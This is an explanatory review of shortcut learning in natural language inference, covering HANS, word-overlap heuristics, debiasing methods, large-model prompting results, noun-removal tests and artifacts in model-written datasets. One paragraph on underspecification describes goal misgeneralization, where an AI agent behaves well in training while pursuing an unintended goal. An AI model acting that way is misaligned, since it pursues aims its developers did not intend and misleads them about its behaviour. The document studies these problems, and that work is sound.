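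These results fit the heuristics, but HANS alone can't prove that word overlap is the cause. Every pair in HANS has complete overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about lawyers and actors would get the same scores. Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence. They used the language model GPT-4o to reword ordinary MNLI pairs so that the two sentences shared fewer words but kept the same relation. When the overlap fell below half, the probability BERT assigned to entailment dropped by an average of 13 percentage points. The rewording often removed other cues too, so overlap may account for only part of the drop.

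### Is HANS too hard?

Low model scores on HANS would mean little if people also did badly. McCoy and colleagues tested people on part of HANS. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76 percent, and three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97 percent. Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92 percent on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Some of its sentences resemble ones known to mislead readers, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leads some people to say that Jerry played the violin.

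But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed pairs (77 percent). If they had relied on shared words, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs.

The 76 percent comes from only 95 of the 200 workers. McCoy and colleagues excluded the other 105 for missing at least one of ten very easy control questions, in which the hypothesis either repeated or negated the premise. This doesn't weaken the comparison with the models much, because the screening removed careless workers but would have kept anyone who relied on the overlap rule. Such a worker would have passed all ten questions, since the repeated sentences share every word with the premise and the negated ones add "did not".

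### Data or architecture?

A model might fail on HANS because it can't represent the relevant grammar, or because the examples in MNLI don't require it to use that grammar. The first explanation is partly true for DA, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". The second is more likely for BERT. Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored zero on pairs with swapped subjects and objects. SPINN's slightly better scores on subsequence and constituent pairs suggest that MNLI contains some useful evidence, which a model with built-in grammatical structure can learn from more easily.

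McCoy and colleagues tested the role of the training data by adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI's training set. The pairs were generated from the HANS templates, but none appeared in HANS itself. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100 percent on all six parts of HANS, and BERT's MNLI score stayed at 84 percent. DA still scored only 26 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

A model could reach 100 percent by memorizing the 30 templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

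| Template left out | Correct label | MNLI only (%) | MNLI plus the other templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "Probably" before a statement | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| Clause after "because" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |

BERT had learned more than a list of templates, since it could now handle swaps it had never seen in training. But when the training data included only entailed passives, BERT got every non-entailed passive wrong, and when the data included only non-entailed passives, it got every entailed one wrong. The extra data had weakened one shortcut but probably taught BERT another, which was to predict the label from the passive construction itself.

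Results on an outside dataset were similarly mixed. Its pairs swap the two sides of a comparison, as in "the cat is nastier than the dog" and "the dog is nastier than the cat." HANS doesn't contain this construction. With the added training pairs, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

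### One hundred copies of BERT

Chance events in training also affect which rule a model learns. McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test the 100 copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather*, which differed only in such chance events and all scored about 84 percent on MNLI. Any two copies gave the same answer to 93 percent of MNLI's pairs on average, but they were much less alike on the non-entailed half of HANS:

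| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| All constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A single training run is therefore poor evidence about how BERT handles swaps, though it gives a fair idea of how the model handles passives. McCoy and colleagues think training can end at many points that fit MNLI about equally well, and small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. They suggest building stronger grammatical assumptions into the models, or training on data with a wider range of constructions.

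Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Several rules can fit both the training data and the usual test, so good behavior on familiar cases is weak evidence about behavior on unfamiliar ones. Goal misgeneralization is a related concern about AI agents, which may behave well in training while pursuing a goal that only happens to match the intended one there. The analogy is limited because a classifier just gives a wrong label when its cue fails, while an agent with the wrong goal could plan and act competently to achieve it. HANS does not test for that kind of behavior.

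### Training against a known shortcut

Researchers have also tried to remove the overlap heuristic without adding new sentence pairs. A common method is product-of-experts training. It starts with a deliberately simple "bias" model that sees only the suspected cues, such as the share of words in common. The main model then trains together with it, and the probability of each label y for a sentence pair x is

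p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_bias(y | x).

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to one. Training adjusts only the main model to raise this combined probability for the correct label.

Suppose that, for a pair with complete overlap, the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. The combined probabilities are also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label is entailment, the error is small and the pair changes the main model little, but if the correct label is neutral, the error is large and training pushes the main model to use other features of the sentences that outweigh the overlap. After training, researchers discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

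Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, and Ravuru and Srivastava both measured the method on HANS, averaging three training runs for each score.

| Study and model | Training | HANS, all (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi, BERT | Ordinary | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| | Product of experts, given the HANS cues | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| | Product of experts, not given the cues | 59.8 | 29.3 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT | Ordinary | 52.4 | 5.4 |
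| | Product of experts | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| | Product of experts with reweighted examples | 65.0 | 36.5 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| | Product of experts | 78.0 | 58.9 |
| | Product of experts with reweighted examples | 78.6 | 61.7 |

When the bias model had the HANS cues, the MNLI accuracy of Alavi's BERT fell only slightly, from 84.6 to 83.3 percent. But its gains on non-entailed pairs came partly from answering "entailment" less often overall. Since the two halves of HANS are equal in size, the table implies that its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98 to about 81 percent. In the version without the cues, the bias model was a weak classifier that had to learn shortcuts by itself, and the losses on entailed pairs almost cancelled the gains on non-entailed pairs.

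Product-of-experts training therefore works much better when someone already knows what the shortcut is. Alavi also tried to find shortcuts automatically by having a language model compare pairs that BERT got wrong or that were difficult for it with pairs it got right confidently. The language model proposed differences in style and sentence complexity but never word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search did find overlap, and their bias model used the cues from that search. But they had prompted GPT-4o to look for patterns that depend on comparing the two sentences, which is a strong hint toward word overlap.

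Better pre-training helped more than either version of the method. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5 percent on HANS, almost ten points more than Ravuru and Srivastava's best debiased BERT. Alavi also used ordinary training and got 77.3 percent from DeBERTa, a later model of the same family. DeBERTa still wrongly accepted 45 percent of the non-entailed pairs, despite scoring 90 percent on MNLI.

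## Whether large language models still rely on these cues

BERT and similar models learned the overlap rule during fine-tuning on MNLI. A large language model that answers from a prompt is not fine-tuned this way, so any shortcut it uses must come from its pre-training text, its later training as an assistant, or the prompt.

### Prompting models with HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from 2023 on 3,000 pairs from MNLI and 3,000 from each section of HANS. The table shows results for six of them, prompted without solved examples. LLaMA2-Chat is a family of open models from Meta, and 7B, 13B and 70B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

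| Model | MNLI (%) | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) | Non-entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 / 88.6 / 77.9 | 97.7 / 48.6 / 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 / 57.9 / 48.8 | 96.2 / 73.9 / 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 76.9 / 72.8 / 60.6 | 40.0 / 46.4 / 25.4 |
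| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9 | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 66.9 / 61.6 / 77.8 | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much like BERT in 2019, accepting nearly every hypothesis in the subsequence and constituent sections. GPT-4 rejected all the non-entailed overlap pairs, including those with subject and object swapped, but it accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Mistral-7B scored high on non-entailed pairs, but it also rejected nearly half of the entailed ones, so its high scores are weaker evidence that it avoids these cues.

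Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Averaged over the three non-entailed sections, their figures for LLaMA2-Chat support this only when the prompt contains solved examples:

| Size | No examples (%) | Three MNLI examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37 | 56 |
| 13B | 16 | 24 |
| 70B | 43 | 3 |

Without examples, the largest model did best and the middle one worst. In the next generation, LLaMA3, the 70B version did worse than the 8B version on non-entailed constituent pairs (11 percent against 40) and subsequence pairs (40 against 48), but better on overlap pairs (97 against 89).

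The MNLI examples in the prompt may have made GPT-3.5 rely more on the shortcut. Its average accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 61 to 24 percent when the prompt included three MNLI pairs, but stayed at 61 percent when the examples came from HANS. Putting a few MNLI pairs in a prompt can apparently have some of the same effect as fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, though with so few examples, the result may depend heavily on which pairs are used.

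Asking models to reason step by step before they answer had mixed results in tests by Yuan and colleagues, who concluded that it "notably reduces shortcut reliance". LLaMA2-Chat-13B's average accuracy rose from 16 to 58 percent on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98 to 55 percent on entailed pairs, leaving its overall accuracy at 57 percent. The model no longer answered "entailment" to almost every pair, but it was no better at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-4 improved on non-entailed constituent pairs, from 80 to 94 percent, and got worse on subsequence pairs, from 73.5 to 61.3. Written reasoning can also just restate the shortcut. Gemini-Pro inferred from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" that the professor recommended the bankers, on the grounds that the two statements were "syntactically identical".

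In a separate test of the negation cue, Yuan and colleagues added an obviously true clause, such as "and green is not red", to MNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent, and it answered "contradiction" more often. But its accuracy also fell, to 67.4 percent, when they added a phrase without negation, such as "and red is red", five times, so the extra text itself probably explains part of the first drop.

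In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS and 91 percent on MNLI. Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed neither score by more than two points. The MNLI score probably isn't comparable with usual MNLI scores, because GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no to whether the hypothesis follows, which is easier than choosing among three labels. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87 percent but lowered the MNLI score to 75 percent, and GPT-4o answered "no" more often on both datasets. As with step-by-step prompting, a higher HANS score can come from a change in which answer the model favors.

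HANS had by then been public for six years, so its templates may be in newer models' training data, and newly written sentences are a better check. *Constructions Are So Difficult* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a small new set of pairs with high word overlap, built around constructions that look alike but differ in meaning, and both models failed.

Searches of preprints in December 2026 found no results from HANS or similar overlap tests for that year's leading models. Researchers still use HANS to test models they fine-tune themselves. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39 and 45 percent of the non-entailed pairs right. With the study's proposed training method, they got 48 and 50 percent right.

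### Taking out the nouns

The best recent evidence comes from a different kind of test, in which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words that a reader needs and counted how many labels the models still got right. For example, without nouns, the premise "The doctor paid the actor on Friday" becomes "The paid the on", and the hypothesis "The doctor never paid the actor" becomes "The never paid the". A reader can no longer tell who paid whom, but "never" still points to contradiction.

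To compare models that start from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the accuracy on intact pairs, s_pert the accuracy on damaged ones, and c the accuracy of guessing (33.3 percent for MNLI). An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means accuracy has dropped to the level of guessing. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8 percent when the nouns were removed, so R = 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72.

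Raw accuracy can make the loss look larger than it is. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of the MNLI pairs, so its R would be 22 if calculated from raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this kind of bias when they had a model's scores for the three possible answers. They subtracted each answer's average score over all pairs, then picked the answer with the highest result. After this correction, DeepSeek's R is 49.

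For contrast, they used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues released in 2020. Its annotators had to write hypotheses that would fool a strong NLI model. A hypothesis whose wording gives away the label is unlikely to fool such a model, so ANLI should contain fewer cues than MNLI.

| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, R without nouns |
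|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

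Every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models differ by only two points on MNLI. The figures for Mistral and Grok may be too low because they are based on raw accuracy, as neither model's answer scores were available.

The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to cues. Many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages, where names and other nouns may matter more. Another of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests helps address this objection. When only nouns and verbs remained, the four large language models they ran themselves scored 30 to 38 percent on MNLI. Keeping adverbs too, which include "not" and "never", raised the scores by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but only 1 to 5 points on ANLI. One would expect this difference if much of the models' remaining performance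 on MNLI came from the old negation cue.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It was also the only large language model to do better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution.

### Memorization as a rival explanation

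MNLI has been online since 2017, and a model that had memorized its pairs might recognize them even with the nouns missing. This would explain the contrast with ANLI only if the models had been trained on more of MNLI. Researchers can check this for the OLMo models because their developers publish the pre-training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of those data for 13-word strings from the two datasets. They found matches for 21 percent of MNLI's premises and more than 70 percent of those in the first two of ANLI's three parts. OLMo was therefore probably trained on more of ANLI's source text, yet it performed worse on damaged ANLI pairs.

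They also compared pairs whose premise appeared in the data with pairs whose premise did not. Only seven of the 80 comparisons, which covered four models and five kinds of damage, showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about four, and the seven differences went in both directions.

This is fair evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but the search misses paraphrases and reformatted copies. A model may also have read a premise without seeing the labeled pair, and the search found too few hypotheses to test them separately. The training data for Qwen and Muse Glimmer are not public, so the OLMo data are only a stand-in for them.

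If shortcuts are the explanation instead, pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can label (Easy pairs) should lose fewer points than Hard ones when words are removed. On MNLI, this held for three models when the nouns were removed. Easy pairs lost 7.5 points less than Hard ones for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 less for Qwen. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed the negation words, Easy pairs lost more than Hard ones.

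The hosted models, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis queried through a cloud service, did not show this pattern. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on Easy pairs without nouns, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. The hosted models may have used cues that the simple classifier can't detect, such as word overlap, or they may have memorized part of MNLI after all.

### Pairs that no model had seen

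To answer this question, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of the pairs, two language models that were not among those tested wrote the hypotheses in one of two styles. For the first style, the models followed MNLI's instructions and were given MNLI pairs as examples. For the second, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labeled the pairs without knowing the intended labels, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those for which the volunteers chose the intended label. This left 168 pairs in the first style and 148 in the second. The other 52 pairs each consist of an old and a new version of a Wikipedia sentence and are not included in the comparison.

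| Model | MNLI style, intact (%) | Cue-free, intact (%) | MNLI style, R without nouns | Cue-free, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 | 98.0 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 |
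| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 |

All eight models kept more on the pairs in MNLI's style, by between 4 points (DeepSeek) and 25 points (Qwen). The models cannot have memorized these pairs, so memorization isn't needed to explain the effect. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs (62 to 74 percent) than on the MNLI-style ones (42 to 59 percent). The hosted models and Grok, which had shown no such effect on MNLI itself, behaved like the others here.

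The sample is small, and all eight models answered the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than the MNLI-style ones, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The new MNLI-style pairs have stronger cues than MNLI does. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5 percent on them, compared with 54.3 percent on MNLI and 41.9 percent on the cue-free pairs.

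The scores of 93 to 98 percent on intact cue-free pairs are evidence against reliance on the familiar cues. They show that the models can draw these inferences without the cues, although the screening probably removed the hardest pairs. A correct answer from "The never paid the" shows that a model can use a cue when it has little else to go on. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the cue when it can read the whole sentence, a question that hypothesis-only baselines also left open in 2018.

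### Hypotheses the model already believes

A model can also label a damaged pair correctly because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test in which each question comes with passages of evidence. Even with all the evidence removed, the models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance. The wording of the questions revealed little about the answers, so the models most likely relied on medical knowledge from pre-training.

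Such knowledge can cause errors in NLI, because the task is to judge what follows from the premise, not what is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and treated "true" as a sign that the model's training text supported it. Then they replaced the premise with a random statement about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true.

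This also distorts ordinary scores. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can get that right just by having learned that Google owns YouTube. The reverse inference fails, since a company can own something it never bought, but the same shortcut would accept it because Google did buy YouTube. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the shortcut gives the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Replacing the names with labels such as "location X" narrowed the gap from 74 to 48 points. McKenna and colleagues inferred what was in the training data from the models' own answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the models rely on what they treat as true than that they rely on memorized text.

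Later models seem better at judging whether an argument is valid without relying on whether its conclusion is believable, at least in formal logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, some with believable conclusions and some without. Six judged validity correctly more than 95 percent of the time, while some of the weaker models seemed to rely more on whether the conclusion was plausible.

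### Artifacts in newer tests

Language models now write many of the datasets that crowd workers used to write, and their text also has recurring patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A BERT model given only the resulting hypotheses scored 86 to 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on the human-written ones.

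The models repeated themselves far more than people had. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses. Of these, 92 percent are contradictions, and they make up roughly a third of all its contradictions. No single word comes close to that in SNLI. Two of Llama's strongest neutral cues, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking labels would not have revealed the problem. They studied unfiltered text from 2023 models, whereas a careful dataset maker would filter it.

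The equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline for multiple-choice tests is to show a model the answer options but not the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, after which Haiku scored 20 percent on the rest, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But stronger models could still answer many of the remaining questions this way. GPT-5.6 got 51.5 percent right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3 percent.

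Ovcharov found no evidence that the models were recalling the exam, which had been public since 2024. They may instead recognize which option states the law correctly. One question asks what children under 14 may do on their own, and a wrong option says "various everyday transactions" where the civil code says "minor" ones. Somebody who knows the code could reject that option without reading the question, and a model that did the same would be using real knowledge of the law.

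Stronger models can gain more from the answer options even when they also see the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than when they had to write an answer without options.

Even if a model scores well without seeing the questions, the test isn't necessarily flawed. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer from the options alone and then to guess what the question had been. They didn't count a correct answer as a shortcut if the guess was right, because the model had in effect worked out the question and answered it. Excluding these cases cut the share of suspect questions on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 83 to 6 percent. Removing the suspect questions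 from all 12 benchmarks they examined did not change the ranking of ten models.
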